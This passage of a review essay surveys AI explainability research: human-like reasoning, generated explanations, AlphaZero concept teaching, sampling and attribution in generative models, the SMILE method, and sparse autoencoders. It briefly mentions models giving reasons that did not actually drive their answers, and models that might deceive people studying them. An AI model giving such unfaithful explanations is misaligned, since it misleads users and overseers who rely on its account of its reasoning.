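| 30 billion | 53.22 | 57.56 | 87.44 | 83.86 |

E and colleagues interpret the losses as a slight downside of alignment. But about three quarters of the training examples were ordinary image tasks, which they added to preserve general skills. Those tasks could account for some of the gains and losses, so the scores don't isolate the effect of human-like judgements.

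More human-like representations may make a network easier to understand, but only in some respects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) extracted internal features from six vision models and analysed responses from 377 people. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new picture or described what the feature represented. They did better with models that grouped things into the same broad categories as people do. Agreement with people on finer judgements of which things look alike did not help, and neither did better performance on standard tasks. These correlations are tentative because the study covered only six models.

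The same study found that a model can seem easier to understand than it is. Participants were most confident when describing the features of the model DINOv2, but it ranked last both for locating features and for agreement between their descriptions.

### Comparisons with the brain

*XAI2Brain* (2026) extends the idea of alignment to neuroscience. It proposes comparing AI systems with human cognition at three levels: representations, the mechanisms that process them, and the interaction between system and user. Mechanistic interpretability would connect the levels, because researchers need to know what a network computes before they can compare that with how people think.

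*XAI2Brain* limits the comparison to similarities in function and information, and denies that artificial and biological representations are equivalent. For example, it likens feature attribution to attention in biological perception but rejects any direct mapping between the two. The paper is a narrative review that offers a research roadmap, and it presents no working system or experiment.

*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Researchers usually test whether a model resembles the brain by predicting brain activity from the model's internal activity. Earlier work found that predictions from brain to model are much worse. A model can therefore score well on the usual test even if much of its internal activity has no counterpart in the brain recordings.

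### The case for human-like reasoning

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for human-like reasoning. They argue that many people want AI that reasons as they themselves would with enough time and information, and that reports this reasoning faithfully. They claim that some people, organisations and governments may trust no other kind of AI to act for them when the stakes are high, not that such AI is always best.

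They see two barriers. One is that nobody can verify most explanations. Developers usually align a model by training it to reproduce people's choices, often with a neural network, and post hoc methods cannot fully explain how the trained model reached an answer. Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, has the same weakness, because the model may cite a principle that had no influence on its answer.

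The other barrier is reasoning that is unfamiliar to the user, which can remain even when everyone can read the model. Several projects fitted weighted sums, like the bank's loan formula, to people's moral choices without testing whether people reason that way. In interviews about who should receive a kidney, many people described rules with thresholds, like the loan officer's limit on debt.

The barriers are not independent. Unless someone can verify how a model reasons, nobody can establish that it reasons like its user.

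### What the survey found

To find out whether people want such systems, Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the US and excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three imaginary systems:

- Process-Hidden AI cannot accurately say how it reached its output.
- Machine-Reasoning AI explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign.
- Human-Reasoning AI explains itself accurately and reasons like "a thoughtful, informed person".

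The researchers told participants to assume that all three were equally accurate. 86.6 percent said they could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI. The question was easy to agree with, since one imaginable case was enough and "thoughtful, informed" is a flattering description.

The answers about 16 specific uses were more divided. A statistically significant majority preferred Human-Reasoning AI for five of them, including advice on moral dilemmas and decisions about bail. People tended to prefer Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud. For weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, they leaned towards the system that could not explain itself.

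Participants also ranked six systems for two life-and-death uses, allocating kidneys and deciding whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable accident. Their first choice was human-like reasoning that they could easily understand and modify. Their second was human-like reasoning that they could understand but not modify, and their third was machine reasoning that they could understand and modify. This ranking is better evidence for the position, because the second and third choices were equally easy to understand and matched the participant's own decisions equally often. Participants seem to have valued human-like reasoning itself, even more than being able to modify the system.

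High stakes made this resemblance slightly more important to people. Participants rated how strongly five qualities would affect their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5. When the stakes were high instead of low, the rating rose by 0.37 for deciding as the user would, the smallest increase of the five, compared with 0.80 for a clear explanation and 0.76 for correcting the user's systematic errors.

The survey measured preferences, so it cannot show that people understand human-like reasoning better. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested this directly. They cite a study in which dermatologists trusted a system more when its reasons overlapped with their own, but greater trust does not show better understanding.

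### How researchers would build it

The research agenda in the ICML paper starts with what people mean when they want AI that "thinks like I think". The phrase could refer to anything from brain activity to moral values. Keswani and colleagues suggest focusing on the considerations people consciously weigh in a particular decision.

Researchers could measure how closely a model's reasoning matches users' own by asking users how they think, but people sometimes misreport this. Researchers could also track users' eyes, or hide the facts of a case and record which ones people uncover first. Another test is to change a factor that someone calls important and see whether their decision changes.

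A model's reasoning need not match its users' exactly. Military medics said they would let a colleague decide which patients to treat first even if that colleague accepted somewhat more or less personal risk than they would. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured patients from their own group. A developer would have to learn which differences users tolerate.

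People's choices can also conflict with the values they state. A hiring manager may claim to value varied educational backgrounds but mostly choose graduates of elite universities. A model trained only on the manager's choices would copy the favouritism. Keswani and colleagues would have the system flag the conflict and prompt the manager to decide how to resolve it.

### Explanatory AI

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, want to change the explanation and leave the model's reasoning alone. They describe a system that recommends a new dose of medicine and lists the contributions of age (+0.12), blood pressure (−0.08) and kidney function (+0.15). These numbers show how the algorithm decided, but the person giving the medicine needs to know why the recommendation makes sense. They propose using generative models to explain this in conversation,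 with medical knowledge and in language that suits the user, an approach they call Explanatory AI.

Meske and colleagues observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, and also interviewed six AI experts. The staff wanted plain language, videos, short instructions and help with wording their records. None of them asked how an algorithm works. But many of their requests concerned everyday care and paperwork rather than a particular model's decision, so this is weak evidence about what people need when a model's recommendation looks wrong. The researchers also designed five sample screens, including one that warns about a risky combination of medicines, but did not test them with users.

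A bigger problem is that asking "Why does this make sense?" assumes that the recommendation does make sense. A fluent language model could write a convincing medical justification for the wrong dose. To guard against this, Meske and colleagues distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its fidelity to what it claims to represent, its factual truth and its agreement with professional knowledge. An explanation may leave out a minor factor, but it must never give a reason that the decision model did not use. If the system cannot verify an explanation, it should normally withhold it.

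Meeting these conditions still requires knowing which factors the decision model used, because otherwise no one can check that the explanation names the right ones. When a system explains medical knowledge without reference to any model's decision, the explanation only has to match its sources to be faithful.

### What human-like reasoning could cost

Requiring a model to reason like people rules out other methods, some of which may work better. Keswani and colleagues reply that the requirement need not reduce accuracy, as Rudin argues for interpretable models. They add that people's accounts of their reasoning could make models more accurate with less data.

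This reply is more convincing for some tasks than for others. If a hospital wants a system to allocate kidneys as its administrator would after careful thought, the administrator's reasoning is an obvious guide. But whether a borrower will repay does not depend on how loan officers think, so a bank has less reason to expect human-like reasoning to improve its predictions. The survey does not show how much accuracy people would give up for human-like reasoning, because participants assumed that accuracy would be the same.

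Human-like models may also repeat human mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a system each judge the same 100 cases and get 80 right. If they are wrong about the same 20, the system never corrects the doctor. If their mistakes are unrelated, the system is right in about 16 of the doctor's 20 errors. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) set out to test a related trade-off, with the hypotheses that people would more readily accept contrary advice from a system whose errors resembled theirs, but that a system with different errors would influence them more overall because it would disagree with them more often.

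Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should copy how people would reason when calm and well informed, rather than when tired or biased. This avoids mistakes that people would disown on reflection, but not mistakes they sincerely believe in, such as an outdated rule that a doctor still trusts.

Familiar reasoning can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Meske and colleagues note that some nursing staff felt more confident after a short, confidently worded explanation, even when they did not fully understand the system. They also cite research in which verbal explanations made people rely more on AI, while numerical measures of certainty could help them find errors. But people who know a line of reasoning well are better able to notice a wrong step in it. Checking the stated reasoning does not protect users, however, if the model reached its answer some other way.

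### Teaching people how the model thinks

People can also adapt to a model's reasoning. *Rationalize* (2026) describes alignment in both directions, in which users adjust a system's goals and assumptions and also learn how its perspective differs from their own.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should act as teachers. It defines agentic interpretability as a conversation of several turns in which a model takes the initiative in helping a user build a better mental model of the system, guided by its own picture of what the user knows. In one of the paper's examples, all of which are hypothetical, a model trained on the whole history of a software project points out patterns that the project's developers had overlooked.

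Studying a model through conversation may miss important behaviour, and it depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues therefore consider methods that inspect the internals more suitable for safety-critical work and for models that might deceive people. Controlled comparisons are also hard to run, because each user's replies change the explanation. One test they suggest is whether the user can predict the model's judgements in new cases, which is a form of simulatability.

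Chess provides some evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

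When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity along the continuation it chose (*z*⁺) and along a worse one (*z*⁻). They then searched for a list of weights *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, so that the weighted activity was at least as high along the better continuation. Among the solutions, they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which sets most weights to zero and keeps the concept simple.

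Each candidate concept had to pass two tests. First, training on examples of the concept had to improve an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves. Second, to count as novel, the concept had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The first test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the second eliminated 27.1 percent of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

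| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). Of the 13 concepts, results improved for eight, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king. It could then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for two pieces worth six. Players normally avoid such exchanges.

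Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more surprising moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions could have tested this, but there wasn't one. The researchers made that comparison only for the early version of AlphaZero, which learned less from random positions than from examples of a concept. They also found the concepts hard to put into words, so even successful teaching did not produce a clear explanation.

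### A replacement or a second aim?

Most of these authors present their proposals as additions to existing methods. Meske and colleagues say that Explanatory AI complements explainable AI, and Kim and colleagues say that teaching does not devalue methods that inspect a model's internals. In *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) ask for explanations that users understand, that are useful in practice and that reflect the model's actual reasoning. They consider none of these qualities sufficient alone.

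In practice, too, cognitive alignment cannot simply replace algorithmic transparency. A bank that says its model reasons like a loan officer has to show that the model applies the officer's debt limit, not just that it agrees with her past decisions. To show this, the bank needs either access to the model's workings or a model built so that it can reason only that way. Even the chess teaching began with researchers analysing AlphaZero's internal activity.

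The case for replacement is stronger if it concerns only what a system shows its users. A nurse gains nothing from a list of weights, but a good explanation in her own terms could help her decide what to do. An auditor must still be able to check that explanation against the model.

The second aim is not new either. In 1983, William Swartout distinguished between explaining what a program did and justifying why that was appropriate, as Meske and colleagues recount. Generative models have made such justifications much easier to produce, but researchers still rarely check whether people understand them. According to a 2025 review cited by Keswani and colleagues, researchers had evaluated fewer than 1 percent of explainability methods for human understanding.

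## What is there to explain when a model generates text or images?

A generative model can produce many more outputs than the bank's "lend" and "refuse", and which one a user sees depends partly on chance. Anyone explaining an output must first decide which part of it needs explaining and how much of it is due to chance.

### Why Sydney?

Suppose a language model continues the text "The capital of Australia is". The network gives Canberra a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.20, Melbourne 0.05 and one other token 0.05 (these numbers are invented). The software then draws one of the four at random according to these probabilities and gets Sydney, which is wrong.

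A user who asks "why Sydney?" may want to know why Sydney had a probability of 0.20. The network calculates nearly the same probabilities each time it receives the same text, so the probability depends on its weights and the prompt, and ultimately on the training data. Perhaps many training texts mention Sydney near the word "Australia", but someone would have to test this.

The user may instead want to know why the software drew Sydney this time. A common method is to assign each token a part of the range from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, then pick a random number in that range. Canberra gets 0 to 0.70 and Sydney gets 0.70 to 0.90, so if the number is 0.83, the result is Sydney. Given these probabilities, the random number alone explains why the software drew Sydney, even though the model gave Canberra the higher probability.

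A developer who wants to prevent the mistake needs to know what makes Sydney more or less likely. Suppose the prompt had been "Many tourists think the capital of Australia is", and the network had given Sydney a probability of 0.50 and Canberra 0.40. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other, are a convenient way to compare the two cities. For Sydney over Canberra, they are ln(0.20 / 0.70) = −1.25 with the original prompt and ln(0.50 / 0.40) = 0.22 with the new one. The extra words raise the log-odds by about 1.48, which multiplies the odds by 4.4. Sydney's probability alone is a less reliable guide, because a rise in Melbourne's probability could be enough to lower it.

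This change has a definite cause, the added words, whichever token the software goes on to draw.

Developers can also change the odds without touching the prompt or the network. The network's raw output is a score *z* for each token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p* = e^(*z*/*T*) / (the sum of e^(*z*/*T*) over all tokens)

*T* is the temperature. Halving it has the same effect as squaring every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The squares here are 0.49, 0.04, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.535, so the probability of Canberra rises to 0.49 / 0.535 = 0.916.

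| | Original prompt | Changed prompt | Original prompt, half the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Other token | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Log-odds of Sydney over Canberra | −1.25 | 0.22 | −2.51 |

At the lower temperature, Sydney would appear in about 75 of 1,000 replies instead of 200. The network's scores are the same as before, so the improvement does not come from the model having learned more geography.

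### From one token to a whole answer

Generating a single token is much like classification, with the whole vocabulary as the categories. Researchers can therefore apply feature attribution to the probability that the next token is "Sydney" much as they would to a loan decision. Longer outputs are harder to explain because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. If the network gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.20 and the full stop after it 0.90, the complete answer "Sydney." has a probability of 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. That probability is low almost entirely because the first token was improbable. If the reply goes on to mention the Opera House, the main reason may be that "Sydney" was already in the text.

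*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) examines feature attribution for generated text, where the words a model has already written play two roles. They are inputs to the next step, so they can rightly receive high scores, but they are also outputs that a user may want explained. In the paper's example, the model replies "Le chien est noir" ("The dog is black"). With the same model, prompt and reply, one gradient method gives different scores depending on whether the target is the next token or the whole reply, and on whether earlier parts of the reply can receive credit. A score therefore means little without a statement of which output it explains and which inputs can receive credit.

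The choice can affect the scores in the Australian example. An analyst might hold "Sydney" fixed and measure how much each word of the prompt contributed to "Opera House". "Australia" could receive a low score because "Sydney" is enough to suggest the Opera House, even though the model would probably not have written "Sydney" if the prompt had been about France.

Other methods work with larger units, such as sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model to score how well the sentences of a prompt and a response fit together, and uses it to find the prompt sentences that matter most for a chosen part of the response. This method does not need to query the language model again for each explanation. A prompt sentence can fit a response well without having influenced it, and the paper describes its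 results as observational, not causal.

Schneider (2024), in the survey *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, notes that a yes-or-no classifier outputs a single bit, while a generated image can contain millions, so nobody could take in the reasons for every detail. Counting bits exaggerates the problem somewhat, because neighbouring pixels depend on one another and people tend to ask about only a few features. Schneider therefore distinguishes explanations of one attribute of an output, such as the tone of a letter, from explanations of all its attributes. Users could choose the attributes they care about, or an algorithm could pick the most surprising ones.

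A whole conversation can need explaining too. If a user gives up on a task after ten exchanges, the cause may be how the user's messages and the model's replies affected each other, which no single reply will show. Schneider also describes a study of price negotiations in which an explanation harmed the side providing it. People asked a language model what criteria it used and then exploited the answer to get a better deal.

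### The range of likely answers

A single reply can misrepresent how a model usually answers. Suppose a model asked 100 times for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" about 70 times. Someone who asks once and gets "Sydney" might conclude that the model has the fact wrong. For a developer deciding whether to release the model, it is more useful to explain the whole distribution of answers than any one of them.

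Chance also limits what prediction experiments can measure. In forward simulation, even a person who knew every weight in the network, but not the random number, could do no better than guess Canberra each time and be right 70 percent of the time. Asking people how often each answer will appear would be a fairer test of what they know.

A diffusion model starts each picture from random noise, which is the main source of chance in the result. Two pictures made from the same prompt can therefore differ in everything the prompt leaves open. To find out what the word "snowy" contributes, a researcher can keep the starting noise the same and change only that word, or compare many pictures made with and without it. Comparing only one picture of each kind, made from different noise, would confuse the effect of the word with the effect of chance.

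### Training data and retrieved documents

People may also want to know where an answer came from, but tracing it to training data is usually impossible. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 95 publications on the origins of language models' data. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, contains up to 15 trillion tokens. Training turns such text into parameters that have no links back to their sources, and the companies behind the leading models mostly keep their data secret.

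Even when the training data is public, it is hard to tell which documents influenced an output. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that searches the open training collection of the language model OLMo for similar documents, as possible influences on the model's response. For the Australian example, it might find pages about both cities. But a similar document may have had no effect on the 0.20 probability, while thousands of less similar ones may each have had a small effect. Removing some documents and training the model again would test directly whether they changed the probability, but this takes far too much computation for a large model. Schneider describes influence functions, which need less computation and estimate how much a training example affected a particular output.

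Many systems search the web or a database before answering and add what they find to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Schneider points out that this makes answers easier to check, because the sources are known and few. If the retrieved page names Canberra as Australia's capital and the reply names Sydney, the reader can spot the mistake without knowing its cause.

Checking an answer against a source does not explain why the model gave that answer. A reply that names Canberra may agree with the page without having depended on it, since the network gave Canberra a probability of 0.70 without the page. Comparing Canberra's probability with and without the page would show how much difference the page made.

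### How SMILE scores the words of a prompt

SMILE (Statistical Model-agnostic Interpretability with Local Explanations) began as a variant of LIME for classifiers. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, extended it to language models and to image editors that follow written instructions. The work is a master's thesis from the University of Hull, which appeared online in 2026. The method needs no access to a model's internals and has five steps:

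1. Make variants of the prompt by leaving out different words.
2. Run the model on each variant. An image editor receives the same starting picture every time.
3. Measure how far each output is from the output for the full prompt. For text, the measure treats words as points in a space where related meanings lie close together, and finds the least total movement that turns one text into the other. For images, a vision network first turns each picture into numbers that represent its content.
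4. As in LIME, give more weight to variants close to the original. The weight is *w* = e^−(*δ*/*σ*)², where *δ* is the variant's distance from the original prompt and *σ* controls how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a simple formula, again as in LIME, that estimates the change in output from the words that are present.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instruction to an image editor has only two words that can be dropped, "make" and "snowing". Without "make", the picture changes by 0.1. Without "snowing", it changes by 0.8, and without either, by 0.9. The formula

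change = 0.9 − 0.1 × make − 0.8 × snowing

fits all of these results, where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing. The sizes of the two coefficients are the words' scores. SMILE displays them as a heat map over the prompt, with "snowing" in the darker colour.

Dehghani's real tests with the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing" gave a similar result. The image editor Instruct-Pix2Pix produced snow when the prompt included "snowing" and none when it didn't, and the word received by far the highest score.

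SMILE runs the model again on every variant, so it captures indirect effects that disappear when an analyst holds part of the reply fixed. If leaving out "Australia" stops the model from naming Sydney, and therefore from mentioning the Opera House, SMILE attributes both mentions to "Australia". However, the method produces only one number per word for the entire output, so it does not show which sentence or which part of a picture a word affected.

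### What the scores show

A high SMILE score means the output tends to change a lot when the word is missing from prompts close to the original. The reliability of the scores depends partly on how well the simple formula fits. The table shows the share of the variation in outputs that the formula reproduced, where 1 is a perfect fit. The language models received the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" and the image editor received the instruction about snow.

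| Variants of the prompt | GPT | Llama | Claude | Instruct-Pix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.51 |

With 256 variants, the formula explained less than half of the variation for every language model. Some of the good results at 32 variants may be due to overfitting, because a formula with seven adjustable numbers can partly fit chance patterns in a small sample. But a standard correction for this lowers GPT's 0.71 only to 0.64, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. The larger samples, of 128 and 256 variants, must contain repeats if each variant only keeps or drops words, because a six-word prompt then has only 64 possible variants, including the full prompt and an empty one.

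A formula that adds up separate effects also cannot represent words that work together, because it gives each word a single score. In "not safe", removing "not" reverses the meaning, but removing both words may simply remove the subject, so the effect of "not" depends on whether "safe" is there.

Sampling adds another difficulty because Dehghani's formulas compare distributions of outputs, while the procedure compares the text generated from each variant with the text generated from the original prompt. In the Australian example, two draws from the same prompt would name different cities 46.5 percent of the time (1 minus the 0.535 calculated above), so a method that compared single draws would often attribute a chance difference to a missing word. This does not seem to have been a serious problem in Dehghani's tests, where the standard deviation of the scores across ten repetitions of one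 analysis was 0.005 for GPT and 0.066 for Llama. It could matter more for prompts with less predictable replies.

To reduce noise, Dehghani discards variants whose outputs do not differ significantly from the original. This also throws away useful evidence, because an output that stays the same when a word is removed suggests that the word does not matter.

Dehghani's measure of accuracy compares the scores with keywords marked as important in advance, so it actually measures plausibility. Claude did best among the language models, scoring 0.88, where random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. But if a model depended on an unexpected word, a faithful explanation would lose points for showing it. For example, such a test would have penalised the right explanation of the classifier of religious posts that relied on the word "Posting".

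The results for stability are mixed. Dehghani added three asterisks to the end of each prompt for the language models, which should not change its meaning, and measured how much the explanations before and after the change overlapped. The average overlap was 0.62 for GPT, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude, where 1 means that nothing changed. If the asterisks changed the replies, a faithful explanation should change too, so these figures could reflect unstable models as much as an unstable method. A similar test on three image editors gave 0.85 for each. A stable explanation can still be a poor one, since for one of these editors, Diffusers-Inpaint, the formula reproduced only 13 percent of the variation and the keyword test gave results worse than chance.

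Dehghani sometimes reads too much into the scores. When the question about the meaning of life ended with "from women's perspective" or "from men's perspective", "women" scored higher than "men" for GPT-3.5. Dehghani takes this as a sign of an underlying association that could bias the model's reasoning. The scores show only that removing "women" changed the replies more than removing "men" did. Judging whether the replies were unfair would require examining their content. Dehghani also writes that the heat maps reveal a model's internal reasoning, but SMILE does not examine the model's internals.

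Dehghani acknowledges several limits of the method. Leaving out words can produce ungrammatical prompts unlike the model's usual input, and the replies may contain made-up content that distorts the scores. Substituting synonyms or paraphrasing might work better. The method is also slow. With 60 variants, one analysis took almost three minutes for GPT and about 20 minutes for Instruct-Pix2Pix. The language models Dehghani tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work on current ones.

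SMILE is most useful for finding which words of a prompt to change. Its scores show someone who wants a snowier picture that "snowing" matters and "transform" hardly does. They do not explain why the network responds to "snowing" as it does, where it learned that response, or why one run placed a snowdrift on the left rather than the right.

### A field of borrowed methods

As is typical in its field, SMILE adapts a method designed for classifiers. *Explainable Generative AI* (Kumarage and Saarela, 2026) reviewed 63 papers on the subject, selected from 261 records in six databases. Eighteen were earlier reviews, none from before 2023, and 45 were primary studies. Most of the earlier reviews concluded that the field relies too heavily on methods from before generative AI, but they differed on whether researchers should adapt those methods or start again.

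The table counts the primary studies that Kumarage and Saarela list under each heading. Some studies appear under more than one.

| | Number of the 45 studies |
|---|---|
| **Type of method** | |
| Borrowed without change | 19 |
| Modified or combined | 26 |
| New | 6 |
| **Evaluation** | |
| Measures of the model's performance | 14 |
| Measures of the explanation itself | 11 |
| Anecdotal evidence, such as looking at examples | 14 |
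| Judgement by experts | 9 |
| None | 13 |

The evaluations are more worrying. Fourteen studies reported figures such as the model's accuracy, which cannot show whether an explanation of the model is good. Another 13 did not evaluate their explanation methods. Kumarage and Saarela note that many studies reported gains in users' trust, satisfaction or performance, but the measures varied too much to combine.

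The new methods include showing users how other people have worked with the same system and using a tool to display how changes inside an image generator alter its pictures. No method specific to generative models worked for all kinds of them.

Kumarage and Saarela argue that LIME, SHAP and similar methods are poorly suited to generative models because they assume a stable decision, whereas generation is a random process with many steps. This is convincing for whole answers and pictures but less so for a single token, since the probabilities that the network calculates from a given text do not depend on which token is then sampled. LIME would have the same strengths and weaknesses in explaining the 0.20 for Sydney as in explaining a loan applicant's 0.58.

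Several of the 45 studies explain why a system chose one label over another, rather than how a model generates text or images. In one, Bird and Lotfi used heat maps to show which parts of a picture led a classifier to label it as real or AI-generated. In another, a language model detected online harassment, and researchers used LIME and SHAP to identify the words that led to its decisions. In a third, generative models helped to explain image classifiers. Explaining a choice of label is a familiar problem, so the use of older methods in these studies is no evidence that researchers lack better ones for generated text and images.

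The review also draws on a narrow set of papers. Its search ended in April 2025 and covered only peer-reviewed papers in English, which leaves out preprints, where much new research on language models first appears. The search terms were variants of "explainable AI" and "generative AI". Papers on mechanistic interpretability often use neither phrase, so the review may have missed much of that field. Kumarage and Saarela acknowledge that their search may have overlooked related work that uses other terms.

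Schneider's survey, one of the 18 reviews, sets out what explanations of generative models should achieve, rather than counting methods or examining their evaluation in detail. Besides familiar aims such as faithfulness, it lists verifiability (an explanation should help people check the output), lineage (a record of who supplied the data and the model), security, cost and an indication of how certain the output is. The survey is more useful for deciding what an explanation should achieve, while the later review is more useful for learning how seldom researchers have tested whether explanations achieve it.

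### Does the distinction need a third term?

Researchers define "explainability" and "interpretability" in several ways when writing about generative models. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) pairs "local explainability", which concerns particular predictions, with mechanistic interpretability, which concerns a model's inner workings. Hohensinner and colleagues call interpretability a passive property of a model and explainability an active process that produces reasons people can understand.

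Kumarage and Saarela propose three parts, which they call the GenAI Explainability Triangle:

- Generative mechanism transparency is the extent to which a system reveals how it produces outputs, including its latent variables, its random sampling and any retrieved documents.
- User-centred interpretability is how understandable, meaningful and useful the explanations are to a particular group of people.
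- Evaluation fidelity is how accurately the explanations reflect what the model really does.

The scheme shows that a system can succeed on one count and fail on another, but the definitions are not entirely consistent. Kumarage and Saarela first define interpretability as how easily a person can understand a model's internal logic, "independent of any explanation provided", but in the triangle they treat it as a quality of explanations. They describe the scheme as a conceptual framework and have not tested it or specified how to measure its parts.

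They also argue that an explanation of a generative model should account for the range of plausible outputs, not one particular output. This is right about the random draw, but a particular output can still have a causal explanation. The user who received "Sydney" can reasonably ask about that reply. "The words 'many tourists think' raised the chance of Sydney from 0.20 to 0.50" would be a true causal answer, even though the draw could have gone the other way.

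The best argument for a third term is that a readable explanation of a generative model's output may not be accurate. The bank's loan formula is its own explanation, so it always matches the calculation. An explanation of a language model's long reply has to leave out nearly all of the calculation to be short enough to read, and somebody has to check whether what remains is accurate. Researchers skip that check when they report only that an explanation exists and that users understand it.

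Yet fidelity differs from mechanism transparency and interpretability because explainability already requires a true account. A false reason for a reply is a failed explanation, however well people understand it. Adding fidelity as a separate goal could suggest that a system might be explainable without it. Kumarage and Saarela come close to suggesting this when they match mechanism transparency to developers, interpretability to end users and fidelity to regulators. End users suffer the consequences when they act on a false explanation, so fidelity matters at least as much to them as to regulators.

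"Fidelity" also has two meanings, and a report of high fidelity could use either. Schneider treats fidelity and faithfulness as the same thing, a precise reflection of the model's reasoning process. Dehghani uses "fidelity" for how well the simple formula reproduces changes in the output, which it could do without resembling the model's calculation at all.

The distinction between explainability and interpretability therefore still applies to generative models, as long as explanations are required to be faithful, but we need to state more exactly what is being explained. For example, "The model gave Sydney one chance in five, and the software happened to draw it" is a faithful explanation of the draw that most people could follow, but it doesn't explain why the chance was one in five.

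## Do the internal parts of a generative model have meanings that people can check?

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out why it gives Sydney a probability of one in five. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record these numbers, but nobody can tell by reading them whether they represent a country, a grammatical tense or nothing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to interpret the numbers through claims that people can understand, such as "this pattern represents Australia", and then test those claims. Many have passed their tests, but no method yet accounts for everything a large model computes.

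### Splitting activations into features

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is then a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns. The best-known tool for separating these patterns is the sparse autoencoder, one of the methods surveyed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. A sparse autoencoder usually has many more internal features than its input has numbers, but only a few can be active at a time.

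For a list of activations *x*, the autoencoder calculates a strength *f* for each feature. It then multiplies each feature's pattern *d* by its strength and adds up the results (plus a constant, left out here):

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training minimises the following quantity over many recorded activations:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the strengths, weighted by λ. All the patterns have the same length, so training cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the patterns.

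Suppose a model had only two neurons, with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder had three features with patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct the activations exactly using the first two features with strengths of 3 and 4, or the third alone with a strength of 5. The penalty is smaller for the third feature alone because its strength of 5 is less than the other two features' total of 7. A higher λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse, and any part of the activations that the features don't reconstruct remains unexplained.

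### Labelling a feature and testing the label

The autoencoder identifies each feature only by a number. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly, then look for what the texts have in common or get a language model to look. If a feature activates most strongly on "kangaroo", "Canberra" and "the outback", the label might be "Australia".

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats such a label as a hypothesis. The label may describe the inputs that activate the feature or the feature's effects on the output. A label about inputs predicts which new passages will activate the feature. To test it, a researcher can show the label and some new passages to a person or a language model, ask which passages will activate the feature, and compare the answers with the recorded activations.

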